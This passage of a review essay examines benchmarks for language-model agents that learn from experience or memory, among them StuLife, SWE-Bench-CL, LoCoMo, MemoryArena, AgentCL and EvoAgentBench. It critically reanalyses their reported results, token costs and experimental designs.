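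Zheng and colleagues blame irrelevant material and the length of the context. The most recent successes may involve none of the skills that the next task needs, but the model still has to read them. On the Linux tasks, Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 0.43 to 0.50 with four trajectories and fell to 0.42 with 32. These tasks take nine to twelve commands each. They dropped shorter tasks because replay had barely helped on them in early tests. That is reasonable in a benchmark for learning, but it makes replay look more useful than it would be for everyday shell work.

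On the knowledge graph, the same model's success rate rose from 0.28 to 0.35 with one trajectory, but it ran out of memory at 16. Sixteen graph trajectories come to about 56,000 tokens, compared with 18,000 for the database. Several current models accept a million tokens or more, so this limit came largely from the hardware, which was graphics processors with 80 GB of memory. Distraction is harder to fix with better hardware. With 16 trajectories, replay raised the success rate from 0.48 to 0.84 on graph questions that take two steps, but only from 0.04 to 0.08 on those that take seven. In the database environment, hard tasks gained more than easy ones. Replay seems to help most when a task is difficult but the record of solving it is short.

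To shorten the prompts, Zheng and colleagues proposed group self-consistency. Ordinary self-consistency asks a model the same question several times and takes the most common answer. The group version splits the replayed trajectories into groups, prompts the model once with each group, and takes the most common answer. On the database tasks with 16 trajectories, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.61 with all of them in one prompt, 0.70 with four groups of four, and 0.75 with 16 groups of one. The average input fell from 17,874 tokens to 6,008 and then to 2,888.

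That saving is per prompt. The figure of 2,888 tokens can't be the total for 16 prompts, because 16 prompts with no replayed trajectories would come to about 18,000. Together, the 16 prompts come to about 46,000 tokens, two and a half times as many as the single long prompt. Group self-consistency therefore fits the experience into a small memory but makes the model process more tokens overall.

It's also unclear how much of the improvement comes from experience. Voting often helps by itself, and Zheng and colleagues give no result for voting without replayed trajectories. Their numbers also vary a lot between runs. Llama-3.1-8B with 16 ungrouped trajectories scored 0.75 in the main results but 0.61 in the comparison with grouping. The best grouped score was also 0.75. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best grouped score on the database was 0.77, compared with 0.76 with no experience.

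### A simulated university term

An agent can solve any LifelongAgentBench task without having seen the others. *Building Self-Evolving Agents via Experience-Driven Lifelong Learning* (Cai, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduces StuLife, a benchmark in which many tasks depend on earlier ones. It simulates a university term in 1,284 tasks: 486 in class, 638 in daily campus life and 160 in exams. The agent studies the student handbook, attends eight courses, uses a limited number of priority cards to get the classes it wants, emails advisers, reserves library seats and joins clubs. A language model wrote most of the text, and scripts set the timetable and the dependencies between tasks.

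An agent needs information from earlier in the term for 554 of the tasks, and must act without a prompt for 628. When the simulated clock reaches 8:00, it must realise that it has a lecture, find out where, and go there. Cai and colleagues describe agents that did nothing when told it was 8:00, because they never checked their calendars, even when the lecture was in them. An agent also loses marks if it books a library seat and doesn't use it, or misses a meeting it scheduled. Explicit feedback is sparse, though after the midterm exams the agent gets extra study tasks on the subjects tested.

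Exams make up 50 of the 100 points in the overall score, StuGPA. Another 30 are for attendance, whether or not the agent answers correctly in class, and 20 are for daily life. The exam score depends on punctuality as well as memory, because the midterms take place in a classroom at a set time and an agent that doesn't turn up fails them even if it knows the whole syllabus.

GPT-5 scored highest of the models that Cai and colleagues compared, with 17.9 out of 100, while a group of students averaged 85.2. Their abstract presents this result as a sign of deep flaws in long-term memory. But in these runs the agents started each task with no history and could carry information forward only by saving it in tools such as the calendar, whereas the students presumably remembered their lectures. The 17.9 is therefore closer to a stateless score than to a measure of learning, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge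 by calling the setup a stateless baseline.

One model, Qwen3-235B, was then tested with several kinds of help. It scored 16.0 without any. Retrieving raw records of past tasks by similarity lowered the score to 11.0, and the agent did slightly worse even on tasks that required old information. MemGPT, a system that organises and manages what it stores, raised the score to 20.0. Agent Workflow Memory, which reuses the steps of successful tasks, raised it to 17.8 and cut the average number of turns from 17 to 14. The drop with raw records fits the results of the two earlier benchmarks, where wrong answers and irrelevant trajectories also hurt performance.

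When Cai and colleagues used the prompt to tell the agent to keep track of time and plan ahead, its success rate in class rose from 2.1 to 5.1 percent. Adding step-by-step recipes for particular jobs to the prompt raised success in campus life from 10.3 to 15.3 percent, but the agent then started fewer tasks on its own. Memory, planning advice and recipes together gave the best score, 21.1. Some of that improvement did not come from learning, because people wrote the advice and the recipes before the term began. MemGPT's four-point gain is a better estimate of what experience added. Normalized as in Continual Learning Bench, that gain is 3.96/83.97, or about 5 percent of the possible improvement.

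Cai and colleagues also tried one method that changes the weights. They had the much smaller Qwen3-8B attempt each task eight times and trained it on the successful attempts, which raised its score from 13.3 to 15.4.

### Bug reports from real projects

Unlike StuLife, whose agents learn about an invented campus, *SWE-Bench-CL* uses real software. It takes 273 issues, mostly bug reports, from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 hand-checked issues. To solve one, an agent must write a patch that passes the project's own tests. The benchmark sorts the issues into eight sequences of 19 to 50, one for each open-source Python project. It is the closest of the four benchmarks to the Ibex job because the agent keeps returning to the same codebase, although the harness resets the code before every issue.

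The sequences follow the dates of the issues, but also put easier ones first. These two orders can conflict, and putting harder issues later could make an agent's scores fall even while it is learning. Issues from the same project are also less closely linked than one might expect. Only 100 of the 273 have a possible dependency on another issue, judging by whether their fixes change the same files. The share ranges from 13 percent for the machine-learning library scikit-learn to 59 percent for the data library xarray. On average, two fixes share only about 11 percent of their combined vocabulary. *SWE-Bench-CL* concludes that agents will need abstract lessons instead of copied code. The low overlap could equally mean that there is little to carry over. *AgentCL*, a later benchmark, found that naive task streams hardly distinguish one memory design from another.

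The proposed agent can run tests and read error messages while working on an issue. Afterwards it stores a summary of the problem, its solution and whether it succeeded, and it retrieves similar entries for the next issue. The metrics include average accuracy, forgetting, forward and backward transfer, learning speed and time use, and a composite score whose weights each user sets. The composite score can count the same loss three times, as forgetting, as negative backward transfer, and in a term that rewards stability.

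These metrics require the agent to redo every earlier issue after each new one. A sequence of 50 issues then takes 1,275 attempts, and all eight sequences together take 5,359, about 20 times the number of issues. The retests might also be a poor measure of retention, because the agent's memory holds its own summary of how it fixed each issue, so it could pass by looking up the answer.

*SWE-Bench-CL* (July 2025) has no usable results. In trial runs with CodeLlama-13B, Gemma 3 12B, Mistral 7B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, pass rates were mostly below 8.5 percent, and memory either made no difference or slightly hurt performance. The runs used the original SWE-bench's test software, which didn't fit the new tasks, so many of the failures had nothing to do with the agents. The paper describes the full evaluation as ongoing.

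In one smaller experiment that did work, the researchers showed a model an unrelated issue and its fix before asking it to solve an issue. Its patches differed from those it wrote without the extra text by an average of 0.45, on a measure where 0 means no difference. The researchers treat this as a danger for agents that retrieve the wrong memories. However, a model can write different patches for the same prompt, and the researchers didn't measure that difference or check whether the changed patches were worse.

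Researchers have since criticised SWE-bench, which *SWE-Bench-CL* draws on. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) calls SWE-bench's pass-or-fail result a coarse signal, because a patch can pass the tests without doing what the developers intended, and because saturation and differences between runs can distort scores. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) argues that the SWE-bench leaderboard can no longer rank its top entries. Neither criticism is about *SWE-Bench-CL*, but saturation would harm that benchmark more, since memory can't raise the score on an issue that the agent already solves without it. Developers would need less than 15 minutes for 142 of its 273 issues and less than an hour for 259, so a strong current agent would probably have little room to improve.

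Some models may also have seen the fixes during training. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) identifies the 300 issues in SWE-bench Verified with the strongest evidence of such leakage. SWE-bench Verified has 500 issues and *SWE-Bench-CL* uses 273 of them, so at least 73 of those it uses are among the 300. A model that remembers the official fix does well without any experience of the project, which hides whatever it might have learned from earlier issues.

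Benchmarks can avoid part of this problem by measuring more than success. *SWE Context Bench* (2026) compares the accuracy, time and cost of agents with and without earlier context, so it can detect a benefit even when context only helps an agent solve the same bug faster. A smaller version has 99 bug fixes and 300 stored trajectories, with labels showing which trajectories relate to which bugs. Researchers can use the labels to distinguish an agent that retrieved the wrong memory from one that found the right memory but didn't benefit from it. *REM* (2026), a study of memory for coding agents, used this smaller version to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

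### How far the results carry over

Even the newest models in these experiments, such as GPT-5, came out in August 2025, and StreamBench's main results come from GPT-3.5 Turbo and other models of early 2024. It's unclear whether anyone has rerun the four benchmarks on 2026 models. Newer papers tend to assemble their own sets of tasks. In *EvoAgentBench*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) criticise LifelongAgentBench and StuLife for not separating the quality of what an agent learned from the effects of task order and memory retrieval. They test Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 on tasks selected from four existing benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. Asawa and colleagues built new task streams for Continual Learning Bench.

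The early results are mixed on whether stronger models gain less from experience. In LifelongAgentBench, the Qwen models that started with high scores gained almost nothing from replay, but Llama-3.1-70B started just as high and improved from 0.81 to 0.90. In StreamBench, GPT-4o gained 21 points on diagnosis, more than the three weaker models gained on average, but only 1.5 points on HotpotQA, where the weaker models gained more than six.

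## Is remembering a conversation the same as learning from experience?

Some of StuLife's agents missed lectures that were in their own calendars. Many memory benchmarks would not detect this failure because they test only recall, by asking the agent questions about what it saw earlier. A test of use checks whether the agent acts on that information in a later task. On the Ibex project, an agent that can name the signal the old core lacks passes a recall test, but it passes a test of use only if its patches work without that signal.

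### A long chat followed by questions

LoCoMo, which Maharana and colleagues released in 2024, is a widely used recall test. Two language models play characters with their own biographies and life events, and chat over up to 32 sessions. Human annotators check the chats for consistency (*RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory*, 2026). The system being tested receives a chat and then answers questions about it.

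Recent papers often use ten LoCoMo conversations, averaging about 16,600 tokens each, and 1,540 questions. *AMA* (2026), which proposes a memory system, counts 841 questions that need a single fact, 282 that combine several, 321 about time and 96 that draw on general knowledge. *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) reports that the full set has 1,986 questions and leaves out the 446 adversarial ones. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) also drops them, because they test whether a system notices that a question has no answer, and most of the systems it compares don't support that. Without these questions, LoCoMo hardly penalises a system for inventing memories, which is a serious fault in an assistant.

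*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes current memory systems as close to the maximum score on LoCoMo. A single top score would mean little, because papers grade the answers differently. *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline for Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2025) uses GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each answer is correct, but also reports F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer and so penalizes correct but wordy answers. LoCoMo is also easier than it was in 2024, because a model that accepts a million tokens could fit about 60 of its conversations into one context.

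*Locomo-Plus* (2026), a harder version of the benchmark, lengthened the dialogues and found that models still remembered single, localised facts but got steadily worse at remembering events spread over time. Performance collapsed on what the paper calls cognitive memory, where a reply has to stay consistent with a constraint from earlier in the conversation.

### Feeding the history in piece by piece

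A model that reads a whole conversation at once doesn't have to select what to keep. *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2026) introduces MemoryAgentBench, which requires agents to make that selection. The benchmark splits long texts into chunks of 512 or 4,096 tokens and sends them one at a time, each with an instruction to memorise it. The agent updates its memory after every chunk and answers questions only at the end. A full history is about 100,000 to 1.4 million tokens long.

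The benchmark covers four competencies. Accurate retrieval means finding the right passage. Test-time learning means picking up a task from examples in the history, such as sorting bank customers' requests into 77 types. Long-range understanding covers tasks like summarising a novel, and selective forgetting means using the newest version of a fact that has changed. The scores below are averages out of 100. The first three systems use GPT-4o-mini, BM25 is a standard keyword search, and the full-context agents drop the oldest chunks when their context is full.

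| Competency | GPT-4o-mini, full context | BM25 | Mem0 | GPT-5-mini, full context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate retrieval | 49.2 | 60.5 | 32.6 | 74.4 |
| Test-time learning | 48.6 | 44.5 | 21.2 | 48.6 |
| Long-range understanding | 46.2 | 35.6 | 20.7 | 66.2 |
| Selective forgetting | 25.0 | 25.5 | 10.0 | 53.0 |

Only five of the twelve retrieval systems in Hu and colleagues' results beat plain GPT-4o-mini at accurate retrieval, although they write that most do. Those five also had an advantage, because the test histories run from 197,000 to 534,000 tokens and GPT-4o-mini can hold only the last 128,000. GPT-4.1-mini, which accepts a million tokens, scored 71.8 without a memory system.

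Agents did worst on selective forgetting. Hu and colleagues tested it with a 262,000-token text made of many pairs of statements, each pairing a true fact with a later version that contradicts it. Each fact has a serial number, and the prompt tells the agent that higher numbers are newer. GPT-5-mini correctly answered 78 percent of the questions that need one fact. On questions that chain several facts together, such as where a certain person's spouse died, it scored 28 percent, and no other system scored above 7. The reasoning model o4-mini could apply the rule in a shorter text, scoring 80 percent on chained questions at 6,000 tokens, but its score fell to 14 percent at 32,000 tokens.

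The name is slightly misleading because the agent can keep both versions of a fact and use the newer one, without deleting anything. This skill is closer to coping with concept drift than to avoiding the forgetting that backward transfer measures. Outside a benchmark, facts also don't come with serial numbers that show which is newer.

Test-time learning, which sounds closest to learning from experience, is more like studying a textbook, because the agent reads examples that somebody else has labelled and never tries the task before the final questions. Mem0 still did badly at it. On the sorting tasks, GPT-4o-mini scored 82.0 with the examples in its context and 32.4 with Mem0. Mem0 extracts and condenses facts from what it reads, which probably loses the pattern across many labelled examples.

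### Learning from a user's reactions

*MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2025) adds the feedback that MemoryAgentBench lacks. It combines eleven datasets in English and Chinese, including legal judgments, science journalism, creative writing and LoCoMo. The model under test, Qwen3-8B, works through four-fifths of the sampled tasks while a larger model plays the user and criticises its answers for up to three turns. The memory system stores these dialogues, and the model then attempts the remaining tasks. Ai and colleagues also ran the model without any memory, which comes close to comparing stateful and stateless runs.

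They tested three dedicated memory systems, A-Mem, Mem0 and MemoryOS, against plain retrieval, which stores past dialogues unchanged and looks up similar ones. Scores in the table are on a scale from 0 to 1. The plain retrieval column shows results for the version that searches whole sessions by similarity of meaning. Mem0 was too slow to finish the general tasks.

| Domain | No memory | Plain retrieval | A-Mem | Mem0 | MemoryOS |
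|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.62 | – | 0.59 |
| Academic | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Legal | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

Ai and colleagues conclude that no dedicated memory system consistently beats plain retrieval, and their results support this. They also write that systems with memory mostly beat the model without it, but this happened in only 12 of 47 comparisons across all their groupings by domain and by task format.

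Ai and colleagues suggest that dedicated memory systems treat everything as facts. If a user complains that a summary was too technical, such a system might store the complaint as an event in the conversation instead of a rule about how to write, which would help next time. The feedback may also be of little use on other tasks. When they let the model answer the same question again after feedback, its score rose on most datasets. But the simulated user has access to the reference answer for many of the tasks, and a real user would often know less, so some of that improvement may come from hints about the solution.

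On LoCoMo, one of the eleven datasets, MemoryOS scored an F1 of 0.46, against 0.38 for the model without memory and 0.57 for plain retrieval. There were only about 50 test questions, so the exact order is uncertain. MemoryOS did better than the model without memory on LoCoMo, but it came last in both the academic and the legal domain. Ai and colleagues think designers have tailored such systems to long inputs with short answers, which is the format of LoCoMo.

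An assistant in daily use also has to handle several kinds of memory at once. The agent on the Ibex project might need to remember both how to run the simulator and that the security architect likes short emails. AgentMemoryBench, from the 2026 workshop paper *Benchmarking Continual Agent Memory for Online Learning, Transfer, and Forgetting*, tests both kinds together by interleaving tasks such as coding and web browsing with long personal dialogues. Its five modes measure improvement, retention, forgetting, generalisation and the handling of conflicting knowledge. The paper reports that designs with a single memory store are limited on such mixed work, and proposes keeping task memory and personal memory apart, with a small trigger that selects which store to read or update.

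Few benchmarks combine agentic tasks with a test of forgetting. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) compares four memory benchmarks and lists none that has both. Of these two features, MemoryAgentBench has only the test of forgetting, and MemoryArena has only the agentic tasks.

### Needing the last result to take the next step

In MemoryArena, an agent has to use what it remembers. The benchmark has 701 tasks, each split into a sequence of about seven subtasks on average. Each subtask is a separate session, and the agent can access earlier sessions only through its memory.

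In one shopping task, the agent buys a television, then a compact soundbar, then a wall mount. The instructions for the mount say that compact soundbars go with articulating mounts, not low-profile ones, but they don't repeat which soundbar the agent bought. When GPT-5-mini used keyword search as its memory, it retrieved the rules but not the record of the soundbar purchase, and bought a low-profile mount. It chose correctly when it had the whole history in its context.

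The other tasks follow the same principle. In group travel planning, up to eight people join a trip one by one, and one traveller may want a breakfast that costs about as much as another's lunch. In web search, each step adds a condition. For the mathematics and physics tasks, experts split research papers into chains of intermediate results.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-5-mini completed with three kinds of memory. Similarity search here means retrieving past text by closeness of meaning.

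| Domain | Tasks | Full context | Mem0 | Similarity search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 150 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Group travel | 270 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Web search | 221 | 6 | 24 | 23 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 21 | 18 | 25 |
| Physics | 20 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Average of the domains | | 16 | 13 | 20 |

The averages give 20 physics tasks the same weight as 270 trips. If every task counts equally, full context completes about 5 percent, Mem0 9 percent and similarity search 10 percent, so Mem0 is no longer last and is clearly ahead of full context. That lead comes from web search, where the record of a task averages 122,000 tokens and a selective memory lets the model read only part of it.

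Some of the failure has little to do with memory. GPT-5-mini made 58 percent of its shopping purchases correctly. If its mistakes were independent, it would get six in a row right only about 4 percent of the time. In a later run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with full context met 89 percent of the travel constraints but completed no trips. Results also depend heavily on the backbone model. *Harness the Memory* (2026) ran the travel tasks with the small Qwen3-8B, which met between 2.6 and 4.0 percent of the constraints with every memory method tested.

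He and colleagues tried to separate the two causes by giving full-context agents the correct results of all earlier subtasks, along with short summaries of how to do them. The success rate rose from 1 to about 3 percent in shopping, from 0 to 5 in travel, from 6 to 11 in web search and from 26 to 42 in mathematics. Most attempts still failed, even though the agents had almost nothing left to recall.

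Good recall can even do harm. In one web search task, an agent had to identify a researcher who got to name a location. The first step was only to find someone whose bachelor's degree came from a different university than their postgraduate degrees, which fits a huge number of people. The agent answered Barack Obama, kept the name in memory through the remaining steps, and gave it as the final answer with 95 percent confidence.

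### Do recall scores predict success?

He et al. contrast near-perfect scores on LoCoMo with low success in MemoryArena, and conclude that recall tests don't show whether an agent can use its memory. But MemoryArena also has longer histories and harder tasks, which could contribute to the gap. MemoryAgentBench allows a closer comparison because seven of its memory systems also appear in MemoryArena. In the table, though, the recall scores come from runs with GPT-4o-mini and the success rates from runs with GPT-5-mini.

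| System | Accurate retrieval in MemoryAgentBench | Average success in MemoryArena (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 60.5 | 17 |
| Similarity search | 53.8 | 20 |
| MIRIX | 47.5 | 13 |
| GraphRAG | 40.9 | 17 |
| MemoRAG | 34.5 | 17 |
| MemGPT | 34.3 | 14 |
| Mem0 | 32.6 | 13 |

Several of these systems were already poor at recall once the history was long, so part of the gap that He and colleagues point to comes from the difference between short and long texts. The two best systems at recall are also among the best at the tasks, although MIRIX is an exception and the differences in success are small. Recall scores seem to be of some use for choosing a memory system, but they are poor predictors of whether the agent will complete a task. GPT-5-mini with its history in context scored 74 on accurate retrieval in MemoryAgentBench but completed only about 5 percent of MemoryArena's tasks.

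Remembering a conversation isn't the same as learning from experience, and acting on a remembered fact isn't quite the same as learning either. According to *MemoryLake on MemoryArena* (2026), shopping and travel tasks mostly require remembering exact facts and preferences, web search requires findings from earlier steps, and only formal reasoning requires reusing a procedure. MemoryArena's main results also don't include a run in which the agent remembers nothing, so they can't show a gain from memory. MemoryBench, by Ai and colleagues, includes such a run and tests on new tasks, which makes it the closest of these benchmarks to a measure of learning. The gains it found were small or negative.

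Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoMemBench*, also found that facts and procedures call for different kinds of memory. They compared 15 memory methods with agents that keep everything in context. Retrieval did well when the agent needed knowledge, while memories of procedures did better when it had to carry out a task, provided the stored experience matched the structure of the new task. No method worked consistently across all settings, and keeping everything in context remained hard to beat.

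### Why keep recall tests?

Recall tests take less work to build and run than a benchmark like MemoryArena. MemoryArena has 4,850 subtasks, and at roughly 100 seconds each, one pass with one memory system takes about 135 hours of agent time. He and colleagues say this prevented them from trying many backbones. The benchmark's mathematics and physics tasks each took experts eight to ten hours to write. In LoCoMo, a system can process ten conversations once and then answer about 150 questions on each. Hu and colleagues also reuse their material, asking 300 questions about five much longer dialogues.

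Recall tests also isolate an agent's memory. When an agent fails in MemoryArena, its memory may have lost the fact or failed to return it, or the model may have ignored it. In one travel task, MemGPT dropped the trip's date and starting city, so the agent looked for flights from New York in 2026 when the group was leaving St. Petersburg in 2022. A single question about the trip would have exposed the loss. In another travel task, the full-context agent had to find a breakfast within 10 percent of the price of a friend's $48 lunch, and it picked one for $19. The price of the lunch was in its context, so it might well have passed a recall test.

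## Why do many task sequences fail to show whether an agent learned?

An agent can remember everything it did and still show no learning if nothing it remembers helps with later tasks. Suppose a sequence mixes the Ibex assignments with a tax return, a travel booking and a poster. Notes on the processor core won't help with the poster, so a careful memory system and a useless one would get about the same score.

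A benchmark needs many more tasks to show learning when few of them can benefit from earlier ones. Suppose a fraction r of the tasks can benefit, and a good memory raises the chance of success on those tasks by g. An agent with that memory will score r × g higher on average than one with a useless memory. If one task in ten has a useful precedent and the memory adds 0.30 on such tasks, the difference is 0.03. When success rates are near one half, the difference between two agents over n tasks has a standard error of about √(0.5/n), so it takes about 2,200 tasks for 0.03 to be twice the standard error. LifelongAgentBench has at most 500 tasks per environment. If eight tasks in ten have a useful precedent, the difference is 0.24 and about 35 tasks are enough.

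Comparing an agent with a stateless run corrects for later tasks being easier and for answers the backbone already knew. But if the tasks offer nothing to learn, the gain is zero for every agent. Only a different choice of tasks can fix this, so Asawa and colleagues chose tasks with a shared structure that a stateful agent can discover and a stateless one can't.

### Building reuse into the stream

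*AgentCL* (Yiheng Shu and colleagues, June 2026) compares compositional and naive streams of tasks. In a compositional stream, earlier tasks produce something later tasks can use, such as part of a solution, a piece of evidence or a way of working. In a naive stream, nobody has ensured that such links exist. The tasks cover coding, deep research (answering hard questions by searching many documents) and language understanding and reasoning.

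The coding tasks come from *HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which pairs each problem from existing benchmarks with a harder problem that builds on its solution. For example, the base problem might be to check whether a date is valid, and the harder one to clean a table of records that contain dates. Yu and colleagues give the model both problems together. In a compositional stream, the agent gets the base problem earlier, so it can reuse the solution only if its memory stored the solution and retrieves it.

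The scores below are percentages from the agents' first pass through the coding streams. They come from Wizwand's *Code Generation on CodeEval-Pro BigCodeBench-Lite-Pro and HumanEval-Pro (1st Pass)*, a leaderboard page that collects published results. ReAct is the plain agent without a memory.

| Memory design | Naive stream | Compositional stream |
|---|---|---|
| None (ReAct) | 44.8 | 44.8 |
| MemProbe | 43.1 | 66.7 |
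| ExpRAG | 39.6 | 62.5 |
| ReMem | 41.7 | 58.3 |
| DC-RS | 35.4 | 48.6 |
| LangMem | 39.6 | 44.4 |
| Mem0 | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 44.5 | 39.6 |

The agent without a memory got the same score on both streams, so neither was easier. On the naive stream, all seven memory designs did worse than having no memory, some slightly and some clearly. Their scores were within 9 points of each other on that stream, but 27 points apart on the compositional one. Agent Workflow Memory was the best of the seven on the naive stream and the worst on the compositional one, so the naive scores would have been a poor basis for choosing a memory.

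The test set seems small. Ten of the sixteen scores are whole multiples of 1/48, which suggests about 48 problems, each worth about two percentage points. The whole spread on the naive stream would then be four or five problems, which could easily be chance. The spread of 13 problems on the compositional stream is much harder to explain by chance.

Shu and colleagues developed MemProbe to study how design choices affect learning. It stores records of interactions, general insights and reusable skills, and filters out unreliable experience when it consolidates these into lasting memory. Filtering makes sense because in StreamBench, storing wrong answers cancelled most of the benefit of having a memory. But the comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect, and ExpRAG, which retrieves earlier experience, scored only about 4 points below MemProbe. On the naive stream, MemProbe did no better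 than having no memory, because filtering can't supply useful experience that the stream lacks. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (Ding, 2026) also uses the name MemProbe, for an unrelated set of 56 test episodes about when a memory should change.

*AgentCL*'s first pass measures plasticity, or how much the agent learns as it goes. Its second pass relates to stability, and its held-out problems test generalisation. The best coding scores listed for *AgentCL* are 66.7 on the first pass and 64.6 on the second, so the gain mostly lasted. On held-out problems, the best score was 71.7 after a compositional stream and 70.8 after a naive one. Practice on linked tasks apparently helped little on new problems that didn't build on them.

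In deep research, Wizwand's *SOTA Complex Task Solving benchmarks and papers with code* gives a best score of 55 on the naive stream and 90 on the compositional one. It gives no score for an agent without memory, so part of that gap could come from easier questions in the compositional stream. Naive streams can also produce unstable rankings. Wizwand's *Agent Task Performance on AgentBoard ScienceWorld Naive Stream* lists two success rates for each of four systems on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments. ExpRAG ranked last on one, with 58.9, and first on the other, with 67.8. The agent without memory scored 64.4 on both.

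### Finding tasks that share a procedure

*AgentCL*'s coding tasks are linked because they were written in pairs. For EvoAgentBench, Gao and colleagues looked for links among 2,605 existing tasks from four benchmarks, covering web research, programming puzzles, bug fixing and knowledge work. Three open models attempted the tasks. A language model then compared the successful and failed attempts and wrote down the procedures that led to success, which Gao and colleagues call Abilities.

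An Ability consists of a procedure, a condition for using it, the limits of where it applies, and supporting evidence from the attempts. For a question made of several vague clues, for example, the procedure might be to search for the rarest clue first and check each candidate against the other clues. Three language models judged whether two descriptions referred to the same operation, and experts reviewed every pair that the models did not unanimously agree to merge. This reduced 7,326 descriptions to 170 Abilities.

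Two tasks are linked if they share an Ability that is specific enough to be useful. A shared topic or codebase doesn't count. Gao and colleagues then chose 528 training tasks and 267 test tasks so that every test task shares an Ability with a training task. Each method builds its store of experience from the training tasks alone, and its transfer gain is

Δ = average over test tasks of (score with the store − score without it)

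Because the store is finished before the test begins, this design avoids the effects of task order, but it can't measure whether an agent retains what it learned over a long stream.

Gao and colleagues tested three automatic methods. Memento retrieves the most similar past case, ReasoningBank retrieves short strategies distilled from past cases, and GEPA uses the training tasks to improve a single prompt for all tasks. Anchor, a reference for comparison, loads skills written from the training tasks' Abilities and uses the benchmark's labels to pick the right ones. The table shows the average change in points across four domains and two harnesses.

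| | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.5-397B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score without experience | 37.5 | 49.2 | 36.7 |
| Memento | −2.4 | +1.5 | −0.7 |
| ReasoningBank | +3.6 | +2.4 | +0.4 |
| GEPA | +1.2 | +3.5 | +5.7 |
| Anchor | +7.5 | +10.5 | +5.8 |

Anchor raised the score in all 24 combinations of backbone, harness and domain. The automatic methods lowered it in 17 of their 72 combinations. Most of these changes are small compared with the standard errors of roughly 3 to 6 points, but in one combination Memento cut Qwen3.5-27B's bug-fixing score from 45.8 to 9.5. Gao and colleagues attribute this drop to Memento retrieving cases that looked similar but needed a different solution.

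They conclude that the training tasks contained useful experience and that the automatic methods failed to extract it or to apply it in the right place. The results support this, but Anchor has help that no deployed agent would get. Its labels for a test task come from comparing earlier attempts at that same task with the correct answer, so they indicate which procedure works there. Anchor's gain is better read as a rough estimate of what ideal retrieval could add. Anchor also differs from the other methods in both what it stores and how it selects, so the experiment can't show whether those methods are worse at storing experience or at selecting it.

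### Switching the memory off

Even on tasks designed for reuse, an agent might do better for reasons unrelated to its memory, such as a hint in the prompt. Xue, Ding and colleagues (2026) tried to rule this out in *PAST-Bench*, a benchmark for personal assistants that keep a user's preferences and routines between sessions. It has 204 episodes in 26 families. Each episode starts with an empty context, so a lesson can reach a later episode only through stored memories, skills or files. In a memory family, the user might state a rule early on and later make requests that depend on it without repeating it.

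Xue and colleagues run every evaluation episode twice with the same prompt, tools, grading and random seed, once with access to what earlier episodes stored and once without. They also run control episodes with irrelevant information, outdated memories or the wrong skill. They accept a gain as evidence of learning only if it is larger than the controls can explain, and they check the logs for signs that the agent saved the lesson and read it back.

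With Hermes, an open-source harness, memory improved the scores of all seven backbones, by between 0.13 (MiniMax-M2.7) and 0.24 (GPT-5.4) on a scale from 0 to 1. Their stateless scores were between 0.49 and 0.57, with Claude Opus 4.6 lowest. A more capable model evidently can't work out a rule that it has no access to, and a test of learning needs such rules.

Averaged over the seven backbones, the gains for the four kinds of family were about +0.30 for remembering facts, +0.26 for replacing outdated information, +0.10 for reusing a procedure, and +0.08 for looking up stored information at the right moment. Most of the improvement therefore came from recall. The gains also depended on the harness. With MiniMax-M2.7 as the backbone, Hermes and another harness, nanobot, both gained 0.13, while Agent-Zero lost 0.08. Nanobot's gain came mostly from updating facts, and it got slightly worse at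 reusing procedures.

Xue and colleagues also tried to improve Hermes, and one of their changes shows that the gain from memory can rise while scores fall. When they made the agent check its store before answering any question that depended on earlier sessions, the gain rose from +0.13 to +0.17, but the score with memory fell from 0.66 to 0.55. The gain rose only because the score without memory fell further, from about 0.53 to 0.38. Their full version, Hermes+, gained 0.15, against 0.13 for the original, but they don't claim an overall improvement because the gains varied by 0.04 to 0.06 between runs.

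### Counting tokens as well as successes

An agent can also learn to get the same result with less work, which a success rate doesn't show. *SEA-Eval* therefore tracks token use over short sequences of computer tasks. In some sequences, the agent does the same task three times and then two variants of it, which might change the file name or website. If the savings disappear on the variants, the agent probably memorised one solution. Other sequences put three unrelated tasks between a task's first attempt and its retest, and some runs begin with 20 irrelevant skills already in the agent's memory. The paper calls it "pseudo-evolution" when an agent keeps succeeding but its token use never falls.

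The table shows average token use, in thousands, on sequences built from 12 easy tasks.

| Agent | First run | Third run | First variant | Second variant | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenericAgent | 199 | 64 | 96 | 140 | 95.0 |
| OpenClaw | 1,905 | 1,119 | 869 | 898 | 96.7 |
| Hermes | 356 | 227 | 234 | 299 | 65.0 |
| Claude Code | 252 | 100 | 172 | 105 | 91.7 |
| Codex | 129 | 115 | 107 | 158 | 85.0 |

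GenericAgent and OpenClaw succeeded about equally often, but by the third run OpenClaw used nearly 18 times as many tokens. GenericAgent cut its token use by 68 percent over the three runs, but on the second variant it still used 70 percent as many tokens as on its first run, so much of the saving applied only to the task it had repeated.

*SEA-Eval* presents OpenClaw as a case of pseudo-evolution and says its token use barely falls with repetition, but these numbers don't fit that description. Although OpenClaw is very wasteful, its token use fell by 41 percent from the first run to the third. On the second variant it was still 53 percent lower, a larger relative reduction than GenericAgent's.

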